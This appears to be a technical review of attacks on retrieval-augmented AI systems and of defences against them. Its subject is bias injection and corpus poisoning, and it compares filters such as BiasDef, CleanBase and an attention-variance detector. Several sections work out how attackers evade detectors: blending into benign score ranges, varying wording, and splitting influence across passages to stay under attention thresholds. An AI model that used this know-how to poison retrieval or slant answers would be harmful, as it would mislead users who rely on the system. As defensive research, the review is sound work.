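The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. An adversarial recall of 0.19 means that about one passage in five was injected, compared with more than four in five without a defence. The bias shift of the set should then be about a fifth of what it was without a defence, but it is slightly larger. Nearly four of the five passages would also have to be benign, although almost none of them were relevant.

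A likely explanation is that someone divided BRRA's adversarial recall by five an extra time. In the first version, all six BRRA values are within 0.01 of the undefended value divided by five. The revised version gives the same six values for BiasDef.

| Adversarial recall | 1 neg. | 5 neg. | 10 neg. | 1 pos. | 5 pos. | 10 pos. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, divided by five | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
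| BRRA, first version | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| BiasDef, first version | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| BiasDef, revised version | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

An intermediate version raises BRRA's two values for a single injected passage to 0.19 and 0.18, close to those without a defense, but leaves its other four values unchanged.

Two different methods are unlikely to agree to two decimals in six settings by chance. The values may have been copied from one row of a table to another by mistake. Or BiasDef's new values might also be five times too small, but then the filter would block almost nothing, which is hard to believe given how much it reduces the shift in the answers. The first version's values for BiasDef are more plausible, since they don't match the undefended values divided by five and they roughly agree with the evasion rates.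 Rerunning the retrieval experiment with Wu and Saxena's code would show which values are right.

Until then, the answers are stronger evidence for the filter than the reduction in adversarial recall. If the revised value of 0.19 for five negative passages is right, BiasDef lets in almost as many injected passages as the reranking methods MMR (0.22) and SMART (0.21). Its advantage would then be that it keeps more benign material and perhaps removes the most extreme injected passages while letting milder ones through.

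### The cost when there is no attack

Without an attack, BiasDef lowers benign recall from 0.64 to 0.55 in the first version and 0.56 in the revised one. In a set of five passages, the average number of relevant ones falls from 3.2 to about 2.8.

The loss follows from how the filter sets its threshold. It finds the cut-off with the largest divergence and drops whatever lies above it. One cut-off always has the largest divergence, so the filter has no way to indicate that there was no attack. The first version looks for a peak away from the ends of the range, but with so few passages the curve is jagged and will nearly always have one.

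Suppose that all ten passages in the example are benign, five with high scores and five with low ones, and that in order of relevance the scores run low, high, high, low, high, low, low, high, low, high. Relevance and bias are almost unrelated here. The largest divergence is only 0.20, compared with 1.31 under attack, but the filter cuts wherever the divergence is largest, so it still removes the most relevant passage. A cut-off just below the first passage gives a divergence of 0.20 for any order of five high and five low scores, so the filter will always remove something.

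Smooth curves may make this worse. A curve based on one or two scores is narrow and close to zero at most other scores, so the divergence can be large by chance. This would favour cut-offs near the top of the ranking, which remove only a passage or two, and might explain why the loss of benign passages is modest.

Without an attack, the answers' average distance from zero on the polarization axis was 0.069 with BiasDef and 0.060 without it. Wu and Saxena conclude that the filter does not remove many benign passages with strong views. But removing the most strongly worded passages on only one side would also make answers more extreme, so the small rise is compatible with some loss of balance. The margins of error, 8% to 9% on each figure, are too wide to support a much firmer conclusion.

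Whether BiasDef is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Against an attack with five negative passages, it raises the number of relevant benign passages by about 1.75 per question, but it loses about 0.45 per question when there is no attack. Counting only these passages, the filter produces a net gain if attackers have targeted more than about one question in five. An operator who cares mainly about preventing slanted answers might accept the loss even if attacks were much rarer.

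A possible remedy is to act only when the largest divergence reaches a set minimum, which would give the filter a detection threshold in the usual sense. The operator could set this minimum by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the passages and recording the largest divergence each time. In the ten-passage example, only 12 of the 252 possible orders of high and low scores (4.8%) produce a divergence of at least 1.31. If relevance and score are unrelated among benign passages, a minimum of 1.31 would leave about 95% of clean pools untouched.

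The shuffling test would miss more attacks. Suppose the attacker had injected only the two most relevant passages, both with high scores, and the other three high scores fell at random among the remaining eight places. The divergence would then reach 1.31 only about 11% of the time. The test could also raise false alarms on some topics. If campaign groups on one side of a dispute tend to write pages that closely match the question's wording, relevance and score will be related even without an attack. The operator would need to know about this relationship among the benign passages to set the threshold correctly.

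## What changes when the attacker or the defender knows the benign corpus?

To set a detection threshold, an operator needs to know how benign passages score when there is no attack. An attacker needs the same knowledge to make injected passages pass as benign. Each may or may not have it, which gives four cases, and a detection rate measured in one case can be badly wrong for another.

Read access to the corpus helps the attacker more than the operator. Attackers know which passages they added, so they can study the rest. The operator sees the same text but doesn't know which passages are benign.

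### The four cases in numbers

Suppose that benign polarization scores on a question are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that injected passages make up half of the candidate pool. The operator flags every passage that scores more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which only 1% of benign passages do. An operator with clean data knows the true mean and standard deviation, but one without it has to estimate both from the pool, including the injected passages.

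An attacker who doesn't know how benign passages score chooses a strong bias, with injected scores that average 3. An attacker who does know chooses a weaker bias, with scores that average 1. The standard deviation of the injected scores is 1 in both cases. The table gives the share of injected passages that the operator flags.

| | Operator has only the poisoned pool | Operator has clean data |
|---|---|---|
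| Attacker doesn't know the benign scores (average 3) | 0.4% | 75% |
| Attacker knows the benign scores (average 1) | 1.8% | 9% |

With clean data, the threshold is 2.33, and three quarters of the scores centred on 3 lie above it. In the poisoned pool, the average rises to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 1.8, because the spread now includes the gap between the two groups. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is injected and leans by $s$, the operator's threshold becomes

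$$\tau=\varepsilon s+2.33\sqrt{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $s=3$, the limit is about 5.7, and fewer than 1% of the injected passages exceed it. The outliers raise the limit so far that nearly all of them fall below it, an effect statisticians call masking.

In this example, the attacker's knowledge of the benign corpus helps only if the operator has clean data. Writing milder passages then cuts the flagged share from 75% to 9%, but also reduces the bias shift by two thirds. If the operator has only the poisoned pool, milder passages are slightly easier to catch because they raise the threshold less.

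When both sides know the benign scores, the operator can still use the pooled test described earlier, which detects ten such passages in a pool of 20 more than half the time. That test needs an estimate of the average benign score from outside the pool, because deviations from the pool's own average always sum to zero, whatever the attacker has added.

Without clean data, the scores alone cannot show which half of such a pool is benign, which is why BiasDef also relies on relevance.

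### How clean the data must be

The estimate does not require perfectly clean data. The next table applies the formula to an attack with an average lean of 3.

| Injected share of the data | Threshold | Injected passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1% | 2.46 | 71% |
| 10% | 3.43 | 33% |
| 25% | 4.56 | 6% |
| 50% | 5.69 | 0.4% |

A bias detector requires an estimate of how benign passages lean on one particular question, and the average for the whole corpus is little use for that. Injected passages usually make up far less than 1% of a corpus of millions of documents, so they hardly affect an estimate of the corpus-wide average. But on a single question, there may be ten injected passages and only ten benign ones.

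An operator can limit the damage by using the median and the median absolute deviation, which are less sensitive to extreme values than the average and standard deviation. When a quarter of the data is injected, this raises the share of injected passages flagged from 6% to about 18%. A few passages known to be benign help more. Ten of them give only a rough estimate of the average and spread, so the operator has to widen the limit to about 2.96 sample standard deviations to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, but the test still catches about 54% of the injected passages.

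In the first version of their paper, Wu and Saxena write that a system that knew the exact relevance and polarization scores of the benign passages could easily filter out the injected ones. They add that some benign passages are also strongly polarized and are not always distinguishable from an attacker's. Clean data therefore help little against an attacker who joins an existing camp, as in the earlier example of two honest camps.

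### A detector fitted to clean documents

In *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a detector for an operator who has clean data. The operator chooses the questions to protect and collects a reference set of clean documents for them. The detector then calculates each document's Mahalanobis distance from this set and flags documents that are far from it. The first version of BiasDef used the same distance measure to find passages close to a suspicious group.

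Suppose the embeddings of the clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.05 in one direction and 0.30 in another. A document 0.2 from the centre in the first direction is four standard deviations away, while a document at the same ordinary distance in the second direction is less than one standard deviation away.

The attack that Xian and colleagues study is simple. The attacker copies a question and appends harmful text to it, such as someone's personal data or dangerous medical advice. If $f$ is the encoder, $q$ the question and $p$ the appended text, they find that adding $p$ moves the embedding roughly at right angles to $f(q)$ when the two texts have nearly perpendicular embeddings. Writing $q\oplus p$ for the combined document,

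$$f(q\oplus p)\approx f(q)+v,\quad v\perp f(q),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(q)^{\top}f(q\oplus p)\approx\lVert f(q)\rVert^2 .$$

The appended text therefore only slightly reduces how closely the document matches the question. Clean documents match much less closely, and their embeddings are often nearly perpendicular to the question's. The poisoned documents' closer match makes them easy to retrieve but also distinguishes them from the clean ones. Embedding length, which earlier defenders had tried as a signal, does not separate the two groups.

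The researchers ran the attack on medical questions in 225 combinations of corpus, retriever, question set and inserted text, with corpora of about 126,000 to 2 million documents. They report that the detector caught their own attack almost perfectly and filtered out more than 95% of the documents from an existing attack.

None of these tests used truthful but one-sided articles. The detector might still catch some, because most of Wu and Saxena's injected passages also match the question more closely than any benign passage does. But it would be detecting their relevance, so it could equally flag an honest page written to answer that exact question. The operator must also know in advance which questions need protection. A hospital could list those on its most sensitive subjects, but the operator of a general web assistant could cover only a small part of what people ask.

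A reference set can also become outdated. If a major study changes the debate on carbon limits, new benign articles will differ from the old ones, and the detector may flag them until the operator updates the set. If the update includes injected documents, the masking problem returns.

### Comparing documents across the whole database

A detector can do without certified clean documents if it searches a large database for unusual groups. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, rely on the fact that attackers often add several similar documents for one question. Their detector connects each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. It then calculates the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity across a random half of these connections, and keeps only connections stronger than

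$$\tau=\mu+2.5\,\sigma .$$

Finally, it flags every group of three or more documents that are all connected to each other, which mathematicians call a clique.

The threshold comes from a database that may already contain the attack, as the poisoned pool does, but the attack is a tiny share of the database. One of the databases has 2.68 million benign documents, so its graph has at least 13 million connections. In the example Jin and colleagues use to motivate the method, the attacker targets 100 questions with five documents each. This adds at most 1,000 connections between documents for the same question, which is far too few to move $\mu$ or $\sigma$ noticeably.

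They tested nine attacks on six databases. Five of the attacks plant instructions for the model. The other four are specific to RAG, including two versions of *PoisonedRAG*; Phantom, whose documents take effect when the question contains a trigger; and GASLITEing, which optimises passages to match several questions at once.

| Attack | Malicious documents missed, average | Range across databases |
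|---|---|---|
| Five instruction attacks | 0–2.0% | 0–6.2% |
| GASLITEing | 0% | 0% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, without access to the retriever | 5.7% | 0–13.0% |
| Phantom | 16.5% | 0.4–34.4% |
| *PoisonedRAG*, with access to the retriever | 34.2% | 0.2–72.6% |

The false-positive rate averaged just under 2%. Removing the flagged documents from the HotpotQA database cut the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* from 97% to 6%.

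CleanBase does worst against the version of *PoisonedRAG* that has access to the retriever. Jin and colleagues explain that this version optimises each document toward the question without making the documents resemble each other. Wu and Saxena's articles also vary in evidence, framing and style, which should weaken the connections between them. But the articles share a question and a stance, and the same language model wrote them, so many pairs may still exceed the threshold. No one has reported testing CleanBase on bias injection.

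The chance that a given injected article belongs to a clique would depend heavily on how many articles the attacker adds. If each pair of injected articles exceeds the threshold with a probability of one half, independently of the other pairs, that chance is 12.5% with three articles, 47% with five and 92% with ten. One or two injected articles can never form a clique on their own. In Wu and Saxena's results, a single negative passage moved the average answer more than half as far as five did, so an attack too small for CleanBase to find can still have much of the effect of a larger one.

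A false-positive rate of 1.8% on the largest database mentioned above removes about 48,000 benign documents, compared with 500 malicious ones in the motivating example. Jin and colleagues found that such losses hardly affected the answers, because the benign documents repeat much of each other's content. The losses could do more harm on an open question. Benign texts that closely resemble each other, such as news reports based on one press release, will often take the same side, so deleting them could tilt the retrieved set even without an attacker.

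### What the attacker gains by reading the corpus

In the revised version of their paper, Wu and Saxena argue that an attacker would need precise knowledge of the benign passages to escape detection. An attacker who does not know where the range of benign scores ends may exceed it and be caught, or stay well within it and have little effect.

Their own results suggest that part of this knowledge is easy to get. The average score of the attacker's eight varied articles was within 0.02 of the benign average. That is only a sixth of the distance to the injected negative passages, which is about 0.12 if calculated from the bias shift of the retrieved set. (Both figures are averages over many questions, and the error on a particular question could be larger.)

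To blend in, the attacker needs to know the spread of the benign scores as well as their average. The articles are a worse guide to the spread, because their scores fall into two separate groups while those of ordinary web pages cluster around the middle, as Ziems and colleagues found. If the articles' scores have twice the standard deviation of real pages' scores, a lean that the attacker measures as one standard deviation is really two. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a test of single passages would then catch 64% of the injected passages instead of 26%.

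An attacker could avoid this mistake by reading the corpus, and for many systems nothing prevents this. Anyone could have found pages like those in WIKI-BALANCE with a Google search. Wu and Saxena generated their initial range of viewpoints, but they mention that an attacker could collect it with a search engine instead. The attacker would have only about ten pages to read per question, and software could score them automatically.

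Outsiders who can add text to a corpus can often read it too, as with Wikipedia, public forums and the open web. One exception is a company's assistant that searches customer emails or support requests, which outsiders can submit without seeing anyone else's. In that setting, it is realistic to assume that the attacker cannot read the corpus. If the corpus is public, a defender who makes this assumption is relying on the attacker choosing not to read it.

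Even then, the attacker may not know which pages the system has indexed, how it splits them into passages or which encoder it uses. An attacker without the system's encoder can still use another one to check whether an article is more extreme than existing pages.

Wu and Saxena also report a result that seems to contradict their argument. Attacks made without knowledge of the corpus overlapped more with the benign passages, and were harder to filter, than attacks made with precise knowledge. This is probably because the better-informed attacker was trying to make every injected passage both more relevant and more extreme than all the benign ones, and could see the corpus well enough to succeed. The injected and benign passages then form two cleanly separated groups, which is the case in which BiasDef works best. An attacker who can't see the corpus sometimes misses that target, and some of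 the passages that miss it get past the filter.

These results compare a blind attacker with one who uses knowledge of the corpus to strengthen the attack. The argument about escaping detection concerns an attacker who uses that knowledge to blend in, so the results don't show that an attacker is safer without it.

### Does an attack on one corpus work on another?

The attacker may also need to know the corpus to get documents retrieved at all. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this with harmful instructions on security topics, in a corpus of 156,777 documents from a large vendor of network security products. Software adjusted the words of each harmful document until its embedding matched the target question. The retriever returned none of the three documents optimised for other corpora, but it ranked all three optimised with the vendor corpus's own encoder first or second, with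 similarities of 0.74 to 0.79.

The contrast is large but rests on only six attempts. If the adaptation made no difference, all three successes would fall among the adapted documents by chance one time in 20. The generic documents fit the vendor's product names, code and formatting poorly, but Thornton had also optimised them for a different encoder. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the corpus from the effect of knowing the encoder.

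Wu and Saxena's attacker had neither and still got a single article into the top five on nearly every question, which suggests that a plainly written article needs neither. However, the attacker wrote a new article for each question. Thornton's generic documents may have failed partly because they covered security in general rather than the specific products in the vendor's corpus.

Thornton's other experiments show defenders how much a detector's performance depends on the benign documents around an attack. One detector looks for rare words. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.40 on Wikipedia articles but 0.01 on a forum for security professionals. Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are unusual in an encyclopedia but common on the forum. The F1 score of another detector, which measures each document's distance from the centre of the corpus,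 fell from 0.18 on Wikipedia to 0.01 on the forum.

Thornton concludes that operators should not assume a defence tested on general knowledge will work on a technical corpus. This applies even more to bias injection, because an article for or against carbon limits uses the same vocabulary as the benign articles on that dispute. A detector of rare words would therefore find little in any corpus that covers the subject.

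### How much of the question must the attacker know?

The attackers in most of these experiments know the user's exact question. In practice, an attacker can guess that people will ask about carbon regulation but not how they will word it. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this knowledge in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They planted five documents per question, each starting with none of the question's words, two of them, four of them or the whole question, followed by unrelated text.

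Their main retriever combines a word-matching score with a simple measure of meaning and returns ten documents. They count a question as exposed if at least one of the ten is planted. The table shows the results when the attacker knows two or four randomly chosen words, excluding short and very common ones.

| Questions | Average number of usable words | Two words: share known → questions exposed | Four words: share known → questions exposed |
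|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims), all 300 | 8.3 | 27.8% → 50.7% | 55.3% → 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long questions | 10.6 | 19.9% → 39.5% | 39.7% → 89.5% |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and health), all 323 | 2.5 | 80.5% → 84.8% | 97.4% → 90.1% |

The long questions are the best test of partial knowledge, because knowing two words of a typical NFCorpus question means knowing nearly all of it. Knowing about 40% of the words was enough to expose nine in ten long questions.

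Sung and colleagues also tried giving the attacker the rarest words in each question, which are the most useful for retrieval. Choosing them requires statistics from the clean corpus, so this version assumes the attacker knows the benign documents. Choosing random words doesn't require this knowledge, and the results in the table show that an attacker doesn't need it.

Xian and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after the attacker had copied the originals. The poisoned document still reached the top two in about 80% of cases for most of the combinations they tested.

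These results cover retrieval only, and they show one planted document among ten, whereas a bias injection attacker with five places to fill wants several near the top. However, the planted documents were not written to discuss the subject. A real article about carbon regulation would contain many of the words in a question on that subject, even if its author had never seen the question.

Relevant benign documents repeat the question's words, so a filter that rejects such repetition strictly enough to stop planted documents also removes most of the evidence the user needs. Sung and colleagues tested a filter that gives more weight to rare words and drops any document containing at least a set share of the question's weighted words. On SciFact, a 40% limit cut exposure to documents with four question words to 5.3%. But even without an attack, that limit lowered a standard measure of ranking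 quality, on which 1 is a perfect order, from 0.465 to 0.082. A 95% limit restored quality to 0.440, but exposure rose back to 78%.

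## Can an attacker who knows the detector stay hidden?

Most of the tests described so far used attackers who made no effort to avoid detection. Measuring how well an attacker can deliberately hide requires a definition of stealth. Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) define it through a guessing game in *Through the Stealth Lens*. They study attacks that plant a false answer, so their results apply only partly to bias injection.

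### A guessing game with two retrieved sets

The game has an attacker, a defender and a referee. The referee picks a question and a false answer, then retrieves $k$ passages from the clean corpus. The attacker, who knows the whole system and the entire corpus, writes passages meant to produce the false answer. These passages may make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the retrieved set. The referee adds them to the corpus, retrieves again, and gives both retrieved sets in random order to the defender, who must identify the poisoned one.

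A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so the measure of success is the advantage over guessing:

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\left|\Pr[\text{defender wins}]-\tfrac12\right|.$$

An attack is $\tau$-stealthy if no defender with realistic computing time (formally, polynomial time) has an advantage greater than $\tau$. A perfectly stealthy attack has $\tau = 0$.

Because the definition covers every such defender, a single good detector can prove that an attack is not stealthy. Evading one detector doesn't prove that an attack is stealthy, since another may still detect it. Wu and Saxena chose not to define such a game for bias injection.

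### Detecting uneven attention

If one passage in ten makes a model give an answer that the other nine contradict, that passage must have had an unusual influence on the answer. Choudhary and colleagues estimate this influence from attention weights, which the model computes as it writes and which control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. They use attention as a substitute for a causal measure because it requires no extra run of the model, and they don't claim that it measures cause and effect.

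Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention from the $i$-th token of the answer to the $j$-th token of the input, averaged over all parts of the model that compute attention. The total for a passage $d$, and its percentage share within the retrieved set $S$, are

$$w(d)=\sum_i\ \sum_{j\in \mathrm{Top}_\alpha(d)}A_{ij},\qquad a(d)=100\cdot\frac{w(d)}{\sum_{d'\in S}w(d')},$$

where $\mathrm{Top}_\alpha(d)$ contains the $\alpha$ tokens in the passage that receive the most attention. Counting only the top five or ten tokens keeps a passage from scoring high merely because it is long. Setting $\alpha=\infty$ counts every token.

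In one test, Llama 2 had to say how many of the six planned central towers of Barcelona's Sagrada Familia were complete. The correct answer was 5, but a poisoned passage led it to answer 3. Tokens such as "3" and "6" in that passage drew more attention than many entire benign passages did.

The passages in a clean set usually have similar shares, so the detector calculates the variance of each set's shares and labels the set with the higher variance as poisoned. If ten passages each have a 10% share, the variance is zero. If one has 30% and the others divide the rest equally, the variance is about 44.

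A deployed system has only one retrieved set per question, so it needs a threshold. Choudhary and colleagues calculated the variance for Llama 2 on each clean retrieved set from RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news. They set the threshold one standard deviation above the average, at 26.2, and used the same value for other models and datasets. When the variance exceeds the threshold, their attention-variance filter removes the passage with the largest share of attention and recalculates the variance. It stops when the variance no longer exceeds the threshold or when it has removed a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set. In the main tests, one passage in ten was poisoned and $\varepsilon$ was 0.1, so the filter could remove at most one passage.

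### How well the filter works on false answers

The researchers placed the poisoned passage directly in the retrieved set, so their results don't depend on whether a retriever would have found it. The detector identified the poisoned set in 78% of cases on average, with rates from 41% to 99% depending on the model, dataset, attack and $\alpha$. Averaged by attack, their figures come to about 84% for hidden instructions and 73% for the fabricated passages of *PoisonedRAG*. The 73% figure is more relevant here because those passages also read like ordinary text.

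Even these rates may make the detector look somewhat better than it is, because they cover only attacks that had succeeded against the unfiltered system. A passage that changes the answer is likely to draw more attention than one that doesn't.

The next table shows how often the attacks succeeded with and without the filter, averaged over five language models and the same two attacks.

| Questions | No filter | Filter, $\alpha=\infty$ throughout | Filter, best $\alpha$ for each case |
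|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 24.3% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| RealtimeQA | 32.5% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 22.5% | 7.0% | 4.8% |

The averages that Choudhary and colleagues quote match the last column, which uses the most favourable $\alpha$ for each model and attack, chosen after the fact. An operator would have to choose $\alpha$ in advance, so the middle column is a better guide. The filter still blocks most attacks. One exception was a small DeepSeek model on Natural Questions, where the success rate of hidden instructions fell only from 33% to 19%. All five models date from January 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

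Without an attack, the filter removed a passage from 24% of retrieved sets on average, and from as many as 36% in some settings. This lowered accuracy by only 4–6% on average, since the other nine passages usually contained the same answer. Some losses were much larger, such as Mistral-7B's drop from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions with Wikipedia as the corpus and $\alpha=5$.

On two of the models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of successful attacks. A false-positive rate of 24% may be acceptable for a filter that drops one passage in ten, but not for an alarm that calls in a human reviewer. If attackers targeted 10 of 1,000 questions, an alarm with these rates would go off for about nine of them and for about 240 of the other 990.

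### Why one set is harder to judge than two

In the game, the defender knows that exactly one set is poisoned, and the other set shows what is normal for that question. An operator has neither advantage, so the 78% rate doesn't mean that an operator would detect 78% of attacks. The operator could get a second set by retrieving from an old copy of the corpus, but still wouldn't know whether either set was poisoned.

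Suppose the detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that poisoning raises the average by $s$. If the two scores in a pair are independent, their difference has an average of $s$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$. The defender wins whenever the poisoned set has the higher score, so

$$\Pr[\text{defender wins}]=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 0.78 corresponds to $s\approx1.09$. To flag only 1% of clean sets, an operator with one set must put the threshold at 2.33, and the share of poisoned sets above it is

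$$1-\Phi(2.33-1.09)\approx 0.11.$$

The same calculation for other win rates gives:

| Games won | Attacks detected at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 10% |
| 78% | 11% | 29% |
| 90% | 30% | 57% |
| 99% | 83% | 95% |

Assuming that the two sets' scores are independent probably overstates how well the detector would work for an operator. Both sets answer the same question and share nine of their ten passages, so their scores probably rise and fall together. Comparing the sets cancels this shared variation, which helps the defender in the game, but an operator with a single set can't make that comparison. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.5, a win rate of 78% would mean detecting only 6% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

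However, the real scores appear to separate better than normally distributed scores would. On the two models with an 86% removal rate, the detector won about 83% of games with $\alpha=\infty$. For that win rate, the formula predicts only about 75% detection at a false-positive rate of 24%. Choudhary and colleagues do not report detection at a false-positive rate of 1%, so the 11% illustrates how much harder the second task is but does not measure their filter's performance.

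### Which assumptions fail for bias injection

Choudhary and colleagues assume in their analysis that poisoned passages make up less than half of the retrieved set. In Wu and Saxena's experiments, only the attack with a single injected passage meets this condition. When five passages were injected, they filled almost the whole set and could share the attention evenly, which would keep the variance low.

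Another assumption is that the benign passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. A contested question has no agreed correct answer, and its benign passages disagree even without an attack, so this assumption fails however few passages the attacker injects.

Like Kumar and colleagues' *RAGuard*, the filter might remove the wrong passage. In the earlier example of four injected passages for stricter carbon regulation and one benign passage against it, the benign passage might draw 32% of the attention and each of the others 17%. The variance would be 36, above the threshold of 26.2, and the filter would remove the only opposing passage. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with factual questions, where the few benign passages that contain the correct answer can draw high attention.

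They also assume that the attack aims at a particular answer and that the poisoned passages contain words that state or strongly imply it, such as the "3" in the Sagrada Familia passage. A slanted answer about carbon regulation has no such word, because it might take a cost estimate from one paragraph and an example from another. The researchers did not test attacks that change an answer's style or other aspects of a system's behaviour.

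The remaining assumption, that the operator can obtain attention weights, holds equally well for bias injection. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the researchers used Mistral-7B's attention weights instead.

Passage length could also cause problems. The benign passages in these tests averaged about 190 characters, while many in Wu and Saxena's corpus are whole articles. With $\alpha=\infty$, a long benign passage could draw the most attention just because of its length, so an operator would need to count only a few tokens per passage.

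The game is easier to adapt than the filter, because the referee could replace the false answer with a stance. In the earlier example, benign passages are equally likely to support or oppose regulation. If the attacker fills all five places, the defender can name the more one-sided set as the attacked one. The sets tie only when the clean set is also entirely one-sided, which happens one time in 16, and the defender then guesses right half the time. The defender therefore wins 97% of games. But an alarm for entirely one-sided sets would also go off for one clean question in 16. If 10 questions out of 1,000 were attacked, about 86% of its alarms would be false.

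### Attacks designed around a known detector

Choudhary and colleagues tested their filter against attacks designed with full knowledge of it. Each attack starts with a poisoned passage and uses automated search to revise it, to try to keep the false answer while spreading the model's attention more evenly. Across two models, three sets of questions and two search methods, the attacks got past the filter and produced the false answer 22% of the time on average, and 35% at most.

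The highest success rate, 35%, is uncertain because the researchers used only 20 questions per dataset, so it represents seven successes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 59%. The researchers also favoured questions on which existing attacks had already worked, which makes these rates hard to compare with the earlier ones.

The attacker needs the model's internal parameters and the exact benign passages that the system will retrieve. Each question took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours of computing, roughly a thousand times as long as an ordinary attack. Choudhary and colleagues therefore regard their adaptive attacks as an extreme case rather than a practical threat. The computing time would deter someone who wanted to poison thousands of questions, but five hours is little for an attacker who cares about one question, such as the subject of a coming referendum. The required access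 is a greater obstacle than the computing time. The search ran for at most 100 steps, so a better method might succeed more often.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measures more clearly what an attacker gives up to blend in. Its attack uses one document per question to plant a false answer, and limits the document's perplexity so that it reads like normal text. Benign passages have an average perplexity of about 28.

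| Attacker's limit on perplexity | Document reaches the top ten | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 87.9% | 59.1% |
| 50 | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 76.3% | 49.2% |

Tightening the limit from 80 to 30 lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points, but the attack still works about half the time. With the limit at 50, a separate perplexity filter caught 8.7% of the attack documents. Two trained detectors, one of which used the Mahalanobis distance described earlier, caught 32% and 34%. Human reviewers flagged 14.7% of the attack documents and 7.3% of benign ones, a difference that could be due to chance ($p\approx0.064$).

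Qian also tested an attacker who knew that the system used a reranker, a second model that re-scores the retrieved documents. The reranker reduced the share of poisoned documents in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%. An attacker who included the same reranker in the search for suitable wording raised the share to 79.4%, but preparing each document took 42 minutes instead of 15. Bias injection avoids much of this effort because its articles are fluent from the start.

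### Spreading the influence over several passages

The attention-variance filter looks for a passage with an unusually large share of attention, so an attacker can try to divide the influence among several. If $m$ of ten passages receive equal shares and the rest divide what remains equally, the largest combined share that stays within the threshold of 26.2 is

$$10m+\sqrt{26.2\,m(10-m)}\ \text{percent}.$$

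| Passages sharing the influence | Largest combined share of attention |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 76% |

An attacker who uses two passages instead of one can draw much more of the model's attention without triggering the filter. Three studies from 2026 examine attacks that spread their content across passages in this way. The attacks in all three studies plant false answers, so any implications for bias injection are inferences.

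In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use two injected passages among the ten retrieved. Neither passage states the false answer, but the model can deduce it by combining them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against five filters, with Gemini-2.0-Flash writing the answers.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO (web searches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 90% | 83% |
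| Attention variance | 72% | 75% | 60% |
| MIS (removes passages that contradict the rest) | 57% | 79% | 76% |
| RAGForensics (a language model judges each passage) | 48% | 51% | 54% |
| FilterRAG (looks for an unusual density of keywords) | 41% | 15% | 57% |
| RAGDefender (groups similar passages) | 29% | 24% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded 60% to 75% of the time against the attention-variance filter, compared with 17% to 49% for *PoisonedRAG* in the same tests. Because Zhang and colleagues' attack needs both of its passages, its success rate suggests that the filter usually removed neither.

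Their attacker also needs far less access than the adaptive one that Choudhary and colleagues tested. The attacker can only send questions and read the answers, with a limit of 25 queries per target, and in most settings it needed about two queries per successful attack. This weakens the argument that evading the filter takes too many resources to be practical.

Besides splitting the false claim in two, the attack relies on short pieces of optimised text in the passages that make the model more likely to trust them. Without this text, and with no filter in place, the success rate on the three datasets was only 40% to 66%. A bias injection attacker who writes plain articles would not have this help. The attack is also far from undetectable, since RAGDefender, one of the other filters tested, reduced its success rate by half or more.

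In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) injected five passages per question into a system that retrieves five, so the attacker can fill the whole retrieved set. Four passages supported the false answer with different styles and reasoning, and the fifth cast doubt on the evidence for the correct one. They tested eight defences, but not the attention-variance filter. Across those defences and an undefended system, the attack succeeded 67% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 53% for *PoisonedRAG*. On Natural Questions, the rates were 61% and 54%.

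On HotpotQA, the new attack improved most on *PoisonedRAG* against a filter that removes passages with high perplexity or an unusually close match to the question. It succeeded 64% of the time, compared with about 6% for *PoisonedRAG*. The gains were also large against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG, which both group passages by the similarity of their embeddings. *PoisonedRAG* succeeded about 2% of the time against both, while the new attack succeeded 29% and 26% of the time, respectively. When Chen and colleagues dropped the limits on how much wording the passages could share, the proportion of injected passages that survived the first stage of TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 90.5% to 42.9%. Without a filter, the attack worked equally well with or without these limits, so varied wording helped mainly by hiding the passages from the filters.

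This evidence is the most relevant to bias injection because Wu and Saxena's attacker also varies the articles. It suggests that filters that group similar passages, and perhaps CleanBase, would miss more of those articles than the results against *PoisonedRAG* imply. The attacker needed no feedback from the filters, only the general idea that near-copies are easy to spot.

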